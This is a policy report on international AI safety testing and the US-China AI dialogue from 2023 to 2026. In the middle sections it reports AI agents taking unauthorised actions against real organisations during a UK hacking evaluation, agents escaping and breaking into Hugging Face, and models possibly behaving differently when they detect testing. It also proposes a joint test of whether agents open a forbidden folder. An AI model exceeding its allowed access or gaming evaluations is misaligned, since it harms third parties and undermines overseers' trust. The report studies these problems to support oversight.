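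The discrepancy on the reading test was harder to resolve, because nobody had made a mistake. The American testers let Llama reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, and it scored 82.7. Singapore and Britain gave it basic instructions and got 77.5 and 73.3. If the three countries had agreed to warn each other about any model that scored above 80 on a dangerous skill, and their results had differed this much, only the United States would have sent a warning. The other two might have suspected it of exaggerating.

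In the February 2025 exercise, testers checked whether safeguards still work when people make harmful requests in languages other than English. They translated more than 6,000 prompts, and Singapore ran them through two models. A third model then judged the answers, and people who knew each language checked its judgments. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but within about 10 to 15% of the English results. In Kiswahili, Malay and several other languages, a model sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions anyway. The judging model was useful as a first check, but mixed answers like these still required human oversight.

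Britain also tested Mistral Large's hacking ability, using a public set of tasks and a private one from France. This time the participants agreed on the instructions beforehand and used the same British software, Inspect, which made the records much quicker to review. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) treats this as one of the main lessons. France had to show its private test to its partners, so they learned more about French testing than about the model, which was already public.

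The third exercise tested agents, which are harder to score because an agent can do something unsafe on the way to a harmless result. Singapore's part used about 1,500 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. The two models behaved safely about 57% and 35% of the time in their best languages, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Some results in the earlier exercise reached 99%, but it used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough.

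The two judging models disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were more lenient. If the judge with the 23% rate disagreed only by being too lenient, a model that human reviewers passed 57% of the time would appear to pass 80% of the time. Governments that rely on an automated judge could therefore agree exactly on a score that is wrong.

In the hacking part of the joint testing, testers from Britain, Australia and the EU varied the settings. Doubling an agent's budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of text) produced almost no extra successes. But the simulated computers had faults in 13 to 40% of the tasks the agents failed. The agents could have worked around these faults, and stronger models probably would have, so some of the failures showed little about what stronger models could do.

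The institutes learned a good deal about testing from the exercises and revealed almost nothing secret. But the exercises gave little reassurance about the most advanced AI, because nearly all the models tested were public. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no published exercise after the one in July 2025, in which the United States did not take part. It also found that the countries leading each exercise ran the models themselves, while Canada and Kenya have no documented runs in any of the three exercises. Allies can accept this, but a rival that only read the results would have to trust that the leading country had run the tests honestly.

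The network has since turned to writing guidance. It completed its first best-practice document around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The document explains, for example, how to choose a test, make scores comparable and record what happened.

### American and British tests before release

In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes tested two models before the public could use them: OpenAI's o1 and an improved version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and also tried to defeat Claude's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, then the two compared findings and published joint reports.

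The American and British results for o1 show why a second tester is useful. In the American tests, o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, and the best earlier model they compared it with solved 35%. British testers used a different set, which included private challenges. On those they rated apprentice level, o1 solved 36% and the best earlier model 46%. A government that saw only one country's results would have thought o1 either better or worse at hacking than the best earlier model, depending on the country.

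The companies later gave the testers much deeper access. Between May and August 2025, OpenAI gave British testers access to unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with the guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the models it uses for monitoring, CyberScoop reported. Anthropic gave researchers from both governments access to Claude at several stages of development and to its system for detecting attempts to defeat the safeguards. A hostile government could use such access to learn how to bypass the safeguards on released models, so Washington seems very unlikely to offer it to Beijing.

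In 2026 the two institutes were still working together, including on the Kimi K3 study. But in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give British testers new models until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not give Britain its Mythos 5.1 model. A senior official said Washington wanted to secure American systems first, and also explained the policy by saying, "Because they're American companies".

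The order of testing matters because the time before release is short. If American officials used their full 30 days and a company then launched the model, British testers would get it on the same day as everyone else.

In October the US administration reversed the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cites the Telegraph. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" that testing would continue but would not promise that the arrangement was permanent. His reason, quoted in Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026), was that Britain relies "on someone else's technology". AISI still describes its American counterpart as a partner, and in October called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently a new name for CAISI.

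Testing another country's models can also cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. In a hacking test that UK AISI disclosed in August 2026, testers gave agents internet access so the agents would have the same tools as a real attacker. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and paused its riskiest hacking tests. By October it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and resumed most of its work, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If Chinese officials had been running an American model when this happened, the two governments might have spent the first days arguing about who had attacked whom.

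### Two nuclear explosions in 1988

American and Soviet scientists ran a joint test while their governments still distrusted each other. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States took 16 years to ratify it, largely because officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately with distant seismographs. The same bomb produces a stronger seismic signal in some kinds of rock than in others. Some American officials believed that the Soviet Union had broken the limit. The United States wanted to measure explosions with cables buried close to the bomb, while the Soviet Union preferred seismographs.

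In the Joint Verification Experiment, the two countries tried both methods on the same explosions. Soviet scientists measured an American bomb in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The shock wave crushed the buried cable as it spread, and the scientists calculated the explosion's power from the wave's speed. Each side could then use this figure to correct its seismograph readings for the local rock.

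*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) credits the experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements. In June 1990 the two presidents signed new rules for checking compliance with the treaty, which came into force that December. The governments added seismic monitoring and on-site inspections to make American ratification easier, according to *Time to Act* (Wallin and Reddie, 2023). But the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test in October, so American inspectors never measured one under the treaty.

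The experiment worked partly because the scientists needed to measure only the size of the explosion, which they could do without seeing the bomb's design. Neither country had to use its best bomb, since the purpose was to test the measuring methods, and a first joint AI test could likewise use an ordinary model. But AI results would be harder to compare. A kiloton means the same thing in Nevada and Semipalatinsk, whereas three friendly institutes could not agree on a mathematics score until they had compared their code. An AI model, unlike a bomb, might also behave differently when it is being tested.

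### Which research rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues examine four ways in which cooperating on AI safety could harm a country:

- The work could make the most advanced AI more capable everywhere.
- It could help a rival catch up or get ahead.
- It could reveal other secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid.
- It could give a hostile partner a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

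They apply these criteria to four areas of research and judge that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification methods and shared protocols than on shared infrastructure and evaluations. They do not rank the areas further.

Verification is well suited to joint work because it usually confirms something a country has already said. For instance, a method for proving how much computing power a training run used would not make the model better. The paper compares such verification with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with cameras of an agreed resolution. A partner could try to build in a way to cheat, but developing the method publicly and offering rewards for finding flaws would make this harder.

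Protocols are written rules and good practice, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights. They mostly record what both sides already know, and neither side needs access to the other's systems. The main danger is political, because governments and companies may push for standards that favour their own industries.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because the same computers can run safety experiments or train a dangerous model. A rival can also learn from evaluations how to get the best performance from its own models. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", a simple instruction that greatly improved results on many tasks. Joint testing can also require access to the model being tested and the systems around it.

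The paper's low ranking for evaluations is a warning about some kinds of joint testing, but the paper does not advise rivals to avoid joint testing altogether. A test of whether a model gives biased answers reveals much less than a test of whether it can attack a power station. Software for running tests, such as Inspect, is also fairly safe to share. However, governments often worry least about the subjects that are safest to test together.

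The high ranking for verification also calls for some caution, because using an inspection method can expose secrets, as Coe and Vaynman found for weapons, even if designing it together is safe. The paper does not measure the benefits of each kind of cooperation. All its authors work at Western institutions, so Chinese officials might rank the risks differently.

### A test the United States and China could run

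A useful first test would measure whether an AI agent respects a limit that its user has set. Testers could ask the agent to prepare a travel budget on a simulated office computer. One folder would contain a finished budget, but the instructions would forbid the agent to open that folder. The folder would be unlocked, so the test would reveal nothing about the agent's ability to attack real systems. But after the escapes of 2026, both governments have reason to care whether agents respect such limits.

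The test could work like this:

1. The governments choose one public open-weight model from each country, such as GLM-5.2 and one of Google's Gemma models, and check that they have identical copies.
2. Each government writes 100 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, and can reject any of the other's tasks that seem to reveal too much.
3. They agree on the instructions, the time limit and the tools the agent can use.
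4. Each runs all 200 tasks ten times per model on its own computers, with no internet connection.
5. A simple program records whether the agent opened the forbidden folder, so nobody needs a judging model.
6. The governments exchange complete records, look for the causes of any differences and publish the results.

Each government would run each model 2,000 times. Suppose the Americans find that a model opens the folder in 6% of runs and the Chinese find 9%. At these rates, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 1.6 percentage points, so the testers would know that their methods differed somewhere. Perhaps the Chinese computers gave the agent more time to look around. Finding the cause would teach the two sides to read each other's records, a skill they would need if one of them later reported that an agent had escaped.

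Neither side would have to reveal a secret model or visit the other's data centres. This arrangement fits Wallin and Reddie's advice to cooperate on broad rules of behaviour and keep private the engineering that gives a country an advantage. The objection that tests teach the rival is also weak here, because a developer that trained its agents to pass would mostly be training them to respect limits. The two institutes would learn something about each other's competence, but that seems a minor drawback.

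A more serious objection is that the agent may behave well only because it can tell it is being tested. Researchers do not know how often this happens. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that, after the British incident, testers were not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. Partly for this reason, the network recommended realistic tasks and tools in its third exercise. Each government could also keep half its tasks secret until the day of the test, so that developers could not train for them.

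These precautions would help, but a bad result would still be better evidence than a good one. If an agent opens the folder, testers know that it will break a simple rule in at least some conditions. If it leaves the folder alone, it may respect limits in general or may have recognised that the office was artificial, an ambiguity the 1988 scientists did not face in their measurements.

Officials could also become too confident in a model that passes a joint test. If an agent never opened the folder in 2,000 runs, it could still do so in about 0.15% of similar tasks. At that rate, a company whose customers gave the agent a million such tasks a day would see about 1,500 violations daily. This estimate holds only if real tasks resemble the test and nobody changes the model or its tools. The two governments should therefore publish the rate and the test conditions, and avoid certifying the model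 as safe.

They also could not apply the result to the models they kept secret. In a later round, each side could run the same tasks on an unreleased model and share only how often it broke the rule. The other side would have no proof of which model the testers had used, but it would know which questions to ask about a surprising figure because the two had worked through the first round together.

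## The dialogue between the United States and China since 2023

In November 2023, the American and Chinese governments first agreed to hold official talks about AI. Since then they have held two publicly known rounds, in Geneva and New York, and have agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Supporters hope regular contact between officials will gradually build trust. But in Kydd's theory of reassurance, a state earns trust by taking steps that an untrustworthy state would find too risky, and so far neither government has taken many such steps.

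| Meeting | What the governments agreed about AI | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | To hold talks on the risks of advanced AI | One round, six months later |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing in writing | No second round under President Biden |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | No known means of checking |
| Busan, October 2025 | Nothing specific | Trade concessions on both sides |
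| Beijing, May 2026 | To start talks again, with no signed text | A first round four months later |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Another round due in November |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | By American accounts, "minimum guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions | No published details by early December |

### From Woodside to Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. Relations were bad. China had cut off most military talks after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan the year before, and the United States had tightened its controls on AI chips a month earlier. The two leaders agreed to resume military contacts and to hold talks on the risks of advanced AI, without saying what the talks should produce.

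American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI. The Americans came mainly from the White House and the State Department, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese delegation. American officials had said in advance that they would not negotiate over chip controls. Afterwards the White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. Both governments called the discussion constructive, but they issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting. They still have different priorities, with the Americans focused on the dangers of AI and the Chinese on chips.

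In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is still the firmest result of the dialogue, because both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting. But it is weak evidence of trust, because the promise required little of either government and neither can inspect the other's launch systems. The United States tightened its chip controls again about two weeks later, and Biden left office in January 2025.

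### A trade deal and a promise to talk

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and talked mostly about trade. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese commitments to stop the flow of fentanyl ingredients, lift export controls on rare earths (metals used in magnets and electronics) and end retaliation against American chipmakers. In return, the United States suspended some of its own restrictions, including a rule that extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it. Beijing's account of the meeting mentioned AI only as one of several promising areas for cooperation.

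The trade promises are a useful comparison with the promise made in Lima because governments can check whether they are kept. American officials can count shipments of rare earths. In September 2026, nearly a year after Busan, the White House said the two sides were still working to bring shipments back to "appropriate levels", as Wu reported. China had evidently not done everything Washington expected, and Washington knew this. If either country broke the Lima promise, the other might never find out.

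AI became a separate subject of discussion when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Accounts differ on what he and Xi decided there. *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026), citing Reuters, says they agreed to launch talks between their governments. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, write that they discussed the idea but did not formalise it. Both accounts could be true if the leaders made an oral promise and left the details to their officials. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, is the most critical, pointing out that nobody signed anything and that the American chips licensed for sale to China were still not being shipped in September.

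Academics were more hopeful. An assessment by Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) credits the summit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists run from Stanford University, describes the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

The American government was meanwhile accusing China of stealing AI technology. In a memo, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, described "industrial-scale" Chinese campaigns to take frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). On 8 September three American agencies, including the NSA, accused six Chinese firms, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation. The agencies said the Chinese government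 was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation groundless.

### Talks under the trade consultations

The first AI talks of Trump's presidency took place twelve days after that accusation. On 20 September the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier for economic affairs, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent told reporters that the two countries now had an AI dialogue and might meet again in about two months. He also said the United States had proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

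China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). AI had been added to the eighth round of talks about tariffs and investment. In Geneva, by contrast, diplomats and national security officials had led the discussion.

<br>

Attaching AI to the trade talks has advantages. Bessent and He meet often, can reach their presidents quickly and have other business they both want to finish, so neither is likely to walk out over one dispute about AI. But the negotiators who discuss AI incidents also bargain over tariffs and chips. A Chinese official might reasonably ask for something in return for an incident report, and an American official might suspect that every safety proposal is an attempt to loosen export controls. Trade officials also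 usually don't know how to tell a malfunctioning AI agent from a deliberate attack.

The analysts Lim and Kok interviewed disagreed about whether trust has to come first. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group thought the substance would come only once the two sides trusted each other. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thought the alert system did not require strategic trust, because both countries could recognise certain shared weaknesses. Sun seems right about setting up a channel, since Washington and Moscow opened their hotline when they trusted each other very little. Chen's point is stronger about using a channel, because officials who suspect a trick may ignore a message sent through it.

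### Two accounts of the September agreement

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the second day, Trump wrote that super intelligence, his administration's name for AI, would be a big topic. He added, "I want to leave it exactly where it is. That is China's position also" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). However, The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes Xi as urging safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs.

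Xi also told Trump that the two countries should each develop their own strengths instead of guarding against each other. This sounds like an objection to American chip controls as well as a call for cooperation. He wanted the two sides to keep talking about the risks and benefits of AI, and to work together to prevent its misuse and keep it under human control. Trump replied that AI mattered to the future of humanity and that the two countries should maintain their dialogue.

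The leaders parted without a formal agreement on AI, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted that Friday in *Before the first AI crisis*. The governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed. The American account is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Russian state agency Sputnik summarised the White House's passage on AI in a Chinese-language report, *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026). The official Chinese wording is in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

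| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence, a term it says both leaders agreed to use | Artificial intelligence |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Channel | For super intelligence incidents | For AI-related incidents |
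| Who will staff the channel | Not stated | Not stated |

The two accounts agree on the main points, which suggests that officials had settled them together. The small difference over the date may come from loose wording. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also gives the date in the American account as "by November".

The two governments' accounts also differ on what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reports. The Chinese announcement does not mention this agreement and uses "artificial intelligence". Two months later, China's state news agency used "super intelligence" for Trump's words and "artificial intelligence" for Xi's. Perhaps Xi only accepted that the Americans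 would use their own term.

The wording could matter in an emergency. Most researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that is far more capable than people, which does not describe the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. If officials took the American name literally, a similar attack on a Chinese hospital would not count as a super intelligence incident, though it would clearly be an AI-related one. The Trump administration uses the two terms interchangeably, so this reading is unlikely, but a written definition would remove the doubt. Bessent originally proposed limiting notifications to incidents that threaten national security, but neither published account includes that limit.

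AI was one of eight items on the Chinese list of results, along with trade, Iran and two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo. In *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*, Wang (2026) reports that the two armed forces separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Different offices may therefore handle AI incidents and military crises. A fast attack by an AI agent could easily look like both, so the offices would need a way to contact each other.

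### What happened in November

Bessent set out the agenda for the next talks on 10 November. According to The Straits Times, he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment "firmly in command". He also said, according to the newspaper, that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. Testing is the most practical of these subjects, but exchanging advice would not give either government access to the other's models.

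It is unclear whether the November round took place. As of 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the talks were still due and neither government had publicly said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Two days later, Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Bessent had said that this meeting would advance the dialogue, so officials may count it as the November exchange. But by early December, neither government appears to have announced a separate session of AI officials or said that the channel was working.

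The silence about the AI talks is more noticeable because China has publicized a trade meeting. In May the leaders also agreed to create a Board of Trade to work out tariff cuts. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the board first met by video on 13 November and that China's commerce ministry announced the meeting within a week. Governments may have reasons to keep an AI meeting quiet, such as the involvement of intelligence agencies. But a secret incident channel would be less useful to the companies and hospitals that need to know whom to call.

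In Shenzhen, Trump told the American broadcaster NBC that he and Xi both thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for super intelligence. He also said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This was a change from September, when he did not want to take the subject further, but a small one, because he said on the same day that he would not allow strong regulation of the technology. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches.

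The other result concerns military AI. Bessent announced it on American television the next day, and Lawder and Chiacu quote him wording it in several ways. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, then that it should not act on its own in "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. An army that let a drone choose and attack a single truck without asking anyone would break the first of these promises but probably not the last.

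The Chinese account does not confirm either result. Xinhua's report of the meeting, carried in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), says that Xi called for closer communication on AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. It mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. Xi's general principle is consistent with what Bessent announced, but China has not published the military promise, whereas it did publish the one on nuclear weapons in 2024. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained how human involvement would work.

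The United States and China continued to compete over chips throughout their talks. The US Commerce Department announced its latest chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He insisted that the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with this competition.

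### What unofficial talks have contributed

Experts from the two countries kept meeting while their governments did not. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts twelve Track II dialogues between China and the West. These dialogues have made at least three useful contributions.

Unofficial dialogues have given people a shared vocabulary. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019 and later published a joint glossary of AI terms. Developing shared terms is slow, but officials will need them to agree on what counts as an incident.

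Unofficial dialogues have produced more specific proposals than the official talks. In March 2024, leading Western and Chinese scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They called for red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, help to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks on their own. The scientists could be this precise partly because they could not commit their governments, and no government has adopted the list as policy.

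Unofficial talks can also maintain contact when official relations break down. China and the United States opened a joint centre for nuclear security near Beijing ten years ago, but rivalry has since stopped their official work in this field. In July 2026 American and Chinese experts met at the centre for the latest in a series of talks that began in 2018, according to NTI (2026), the American non-profit that helped organise them. The case concerns nuclear security rather than AI, but it suggests that contacts between experts are more durable than official ones.

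It is harder to show that Track II talks have changed what governments do. Experts had been discussing human control of nuclear launches for years before the Lima statement, but officials could easily have thought of the idea themselves. Track II participants may also be unrepresentative, because people who think such talks are a waste of time usually don't attend.

### A survey of thirteen experts

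A small survey published in September 2026 found that former US officials who had negotiated with China expected less from talks on AI than people involved in unofficial talks. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now researches AI safety, reported the results in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Seven respondents had taken part in official dialogues with China under Presidents Obama, Trump or Biden, and the other six were involved in unofficial (Track II) talks on AI safety.

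Each person rated twelve possible topics from 1 to 5, once for feasibility and once for value. Feasibility meant the chance that official talks could make meaningful progress, and value meant how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. But the former officials put only two topics above 50% feasibility:

- reducing nuclear risk, on which the governments had already reached an agreement
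- using new AI models to find and repair flaws in open-source software, which anyone can use and inspect

The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the topics that ranked highest were chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive threats, biosecurity controls on models, dangers from terrorists and other non-state groups, and nuclear risk.

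A sample of seven officials is too small to give reliable percentages. Suppose that 50% corresponds to 3, the middle of the scale, and that one topic averaged 3.1 and another 2.9. If one official changed an answer by two points, that topic's average would move by almost 0.3, enough to move either topic across the 50% line. Even if the seven had been drawn at random and their answers varied by about one point, the margin of error on each average would be roughly 0.9 points in either direction.

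Kimmel recruited the officials through professional contacts and the Track II participants through contacts and referrals, so neither group was a random sample. Former officials who know someone working on AI safety may be more sympathetic to such talks than their colleagues, in which case the typical former official would be even more pessimistic. The difference between the groups across almost all twelve topics is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same six people rated every topic and one very hopeful person could raise the Track II average on all of them.

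The survey also cannot show what Chinese officials would accept, because the official group contained only Americans. Former officials may be pessimistic because they know how such talks fail, or because they are used to failures on other subjects. Kimmel's results are most useful as a list of topics to try and reasons for caution. Negotiators could compare them with the views of a larger group that included Chinese officials.

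The ranking makes sense regardless of the sample, because the two governments can discuss terrorists who want to build a biological weapon without either admitting wrongdoing, and both would gain from stopping them. When they discuss distillation or state hacking, each is accusing the other. Bessent's published agenda does not specifically mention biological weapons or terrorism, though talks about testing models could cover both.

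Kimmel also suggests asking companies, scientists and other outsiders which safety measures would fail without the other country's help. Washington invited public comments before it set up the Board of Trade and could do the same for AI. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that one weakness of the planned alert system is that it does not involve the private sector. Consulting outsiders would help with this.

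### Whether talking helps

Former American officials have argued that talks serve the national interest even without an agreement. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said that dialogue lets Americans see where China is going with AI, how it is getting there and where it has failed. She also mentioned understanding Chinese vulnerabilities and how to exploit them (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

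This is a reasonable argument for going to a meeting, but gathering intelligence is a poor way to build trust. If Chinese officials think the Americans have come to look for weaknesses, they will reveal as little as possible, so talks held mainly for this purpose will probably produce less and less intelligence. Chinese officials can also use the same meetings to learn about American weaknesses.

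The case for regular contact is better, because officials who have met several times know whom to call and are less likely to misread a clumsy message. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, welcomed the September agreement because it relied on working-level contacts as well as the two leaders' personal relationship. Kimmel adds that public support from the presidents gives lower-level officials political cover for practical work.

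Critics in Washington think China gains from talks that produce no results. Long negotiations can delay new restrictions, and attending them helps a government look responsible. Kimmel, who sets out this argument without accepting it, notes that American leaders may also want such talks, perhaps to add a success to an otherwise difficult summit. The critics can point to a 2015 agreement in which both countries promised not to steal trade secrets for their own companies by hacking. It did not last, and it could not be enforced because neither side trusted the other to judge the purpose of a hack.

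The record since 2023 gives only limited support to the fear that talks cause delay. The United States tightened chip controls shortly before Woodside, shortly after Lima and in the same week as Shenzhen, so the AI talks have not obviously deterred it from acting. It suspended some export restrictions after Busan, but as part of a trade deal. The danger may be greater now that AI is part of the trade consultations, because a concession on chips could be presented as a condition for progress on safety.

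China, by contrast, worries that safety talks could lock in America's lead. Its state media have accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Kimmel expects Beijing to be wary of ambitious proposals such as Plan A, which includes declarations of computing power and a pause in AI training by 2029, because a country that is behind has the most to lose from stopping. Some prominent American supporters of caution give Beijing reason to worry. In a September essay calling for a slowdown, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world.

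These motives make attendance at talks a poor guide to intentions. Suppose American officials think there is a 30% chance that China sincerely wants to reduce AI risks. If a sincere government would attend talks 95% of the time and one that wanted only delay or a better image would attend 90% of the time, China's attendance should raise their estimate only to 31%. Now suppose China reports an embarrassing accident at one of its companies. If a sincere government would do this 60% of the time and an insincere one 10% of the time, the estimate should rise from 30% to 72%. Chinese officials could reason about the United States in the same way.

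The talks may have given the two governments a way to build trust without building much of it yet. American accusations of model copying grew more serious between May and September, and the two governments still describe some of their agreements differently. But the dialogue is now harder to interrupt. In 2022 China suspended several dialogues over a visit to Taiwan, but in 2026 it went ahead with AI talks less than two weeks after three American agencies accused its leading AI companies of theft.

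Warm relations between the presidents and a trade truce may explain much of that. The truce lasts until 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. It is unclear whether the AI dialogue would continue if trade relations worsened.

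## What allies and states without advanced AI can claim

Even if the new incident channel between Washington and Beijing works well, it will connect only two of the United Nations' 193 members. The others range from close American allies with skilled AI testers to countries with hardly any computer scientists. When a foreign model endangers them, they might claim a warning, protection or a say in what happens to the model. The state that holds the model can accept one of these claims and reject the others, and most of its reasons for refusing apply to only some of them.

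### A warning, protection or a say

The claim to a warning is the easiest to defend. It follows from the argument that whoever knows of a hidden danger should tell the people it threatens, and a warning takes little effort to send. The American advice on cryptography in December recommended precautions without explaining any attack, which gives officials a precedent to follow, though they may worry that a warning would help attackers or reveal how far ahead their country is.

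Protection can mean software with its flaws repaired, or access to the tools that find those flaws. When Microsoft or Apple repairs its operating system, users in every country can install the patch, so the company spends almost nothing extra to share it abroad. Sharing access to an AI model that finds flaws is riskier, because the same model can help its user exploit them.

Patches also have a drawback for countries with few engineers, since attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Suppose criminals need five days to build an attack this way. A bank that installs the patch within three days avoids the attack, but a hospital that takes 30 days is exposed for 25. A serious claim to protection therefore includes help with installing patches.

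A say over advanced AI could mean anything from consultation to a veto. Governments already regulate what foreign companies sell within their borders, but a veto over what an American company may build in California would be a much bigger demand. If 193 governments each had a veto, a rival could block harmless models to slow the leader down. This objection is weak against consultation, which might take a few days of an American review that can already last 30 days. People exposed to a risk without their consent can reasonably claim to be heard about it, even if someone else decides.

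### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let attackers crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic feared that criminals or hostile states would use such a model to attack banks, hospitals and power grids.

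To give defenders a head start, the company gave the model to eleven launch partners, all headquartered in the United States, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft. It also gave the model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Britain's AI Security Institute was also able to test it, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

With the announcement, Anthropic warned every government on the same day, without using any diplomatic channel, but it gave few details about unrepaired flaws. For many of these, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the flaw from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check that it matches. A match would show that the company already knew about the flaw in April, but until then the hash gives defenders nothing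 to act on.

Officials and bankers outside the United States worried that they would learn less about Anthropic's Mythos model than their American counterparts, according to PYMNTS's *Global Finance Chiefs Call for Mythos Information Sharing*. Three Indian payment companies asked to test the model on their own systems, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). Retail Banker International reported that Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, wanted all institutions to have access. Giving them all access would have been fair to the banks, but each new user increases the risk that the model will reach someone who would misuse it.

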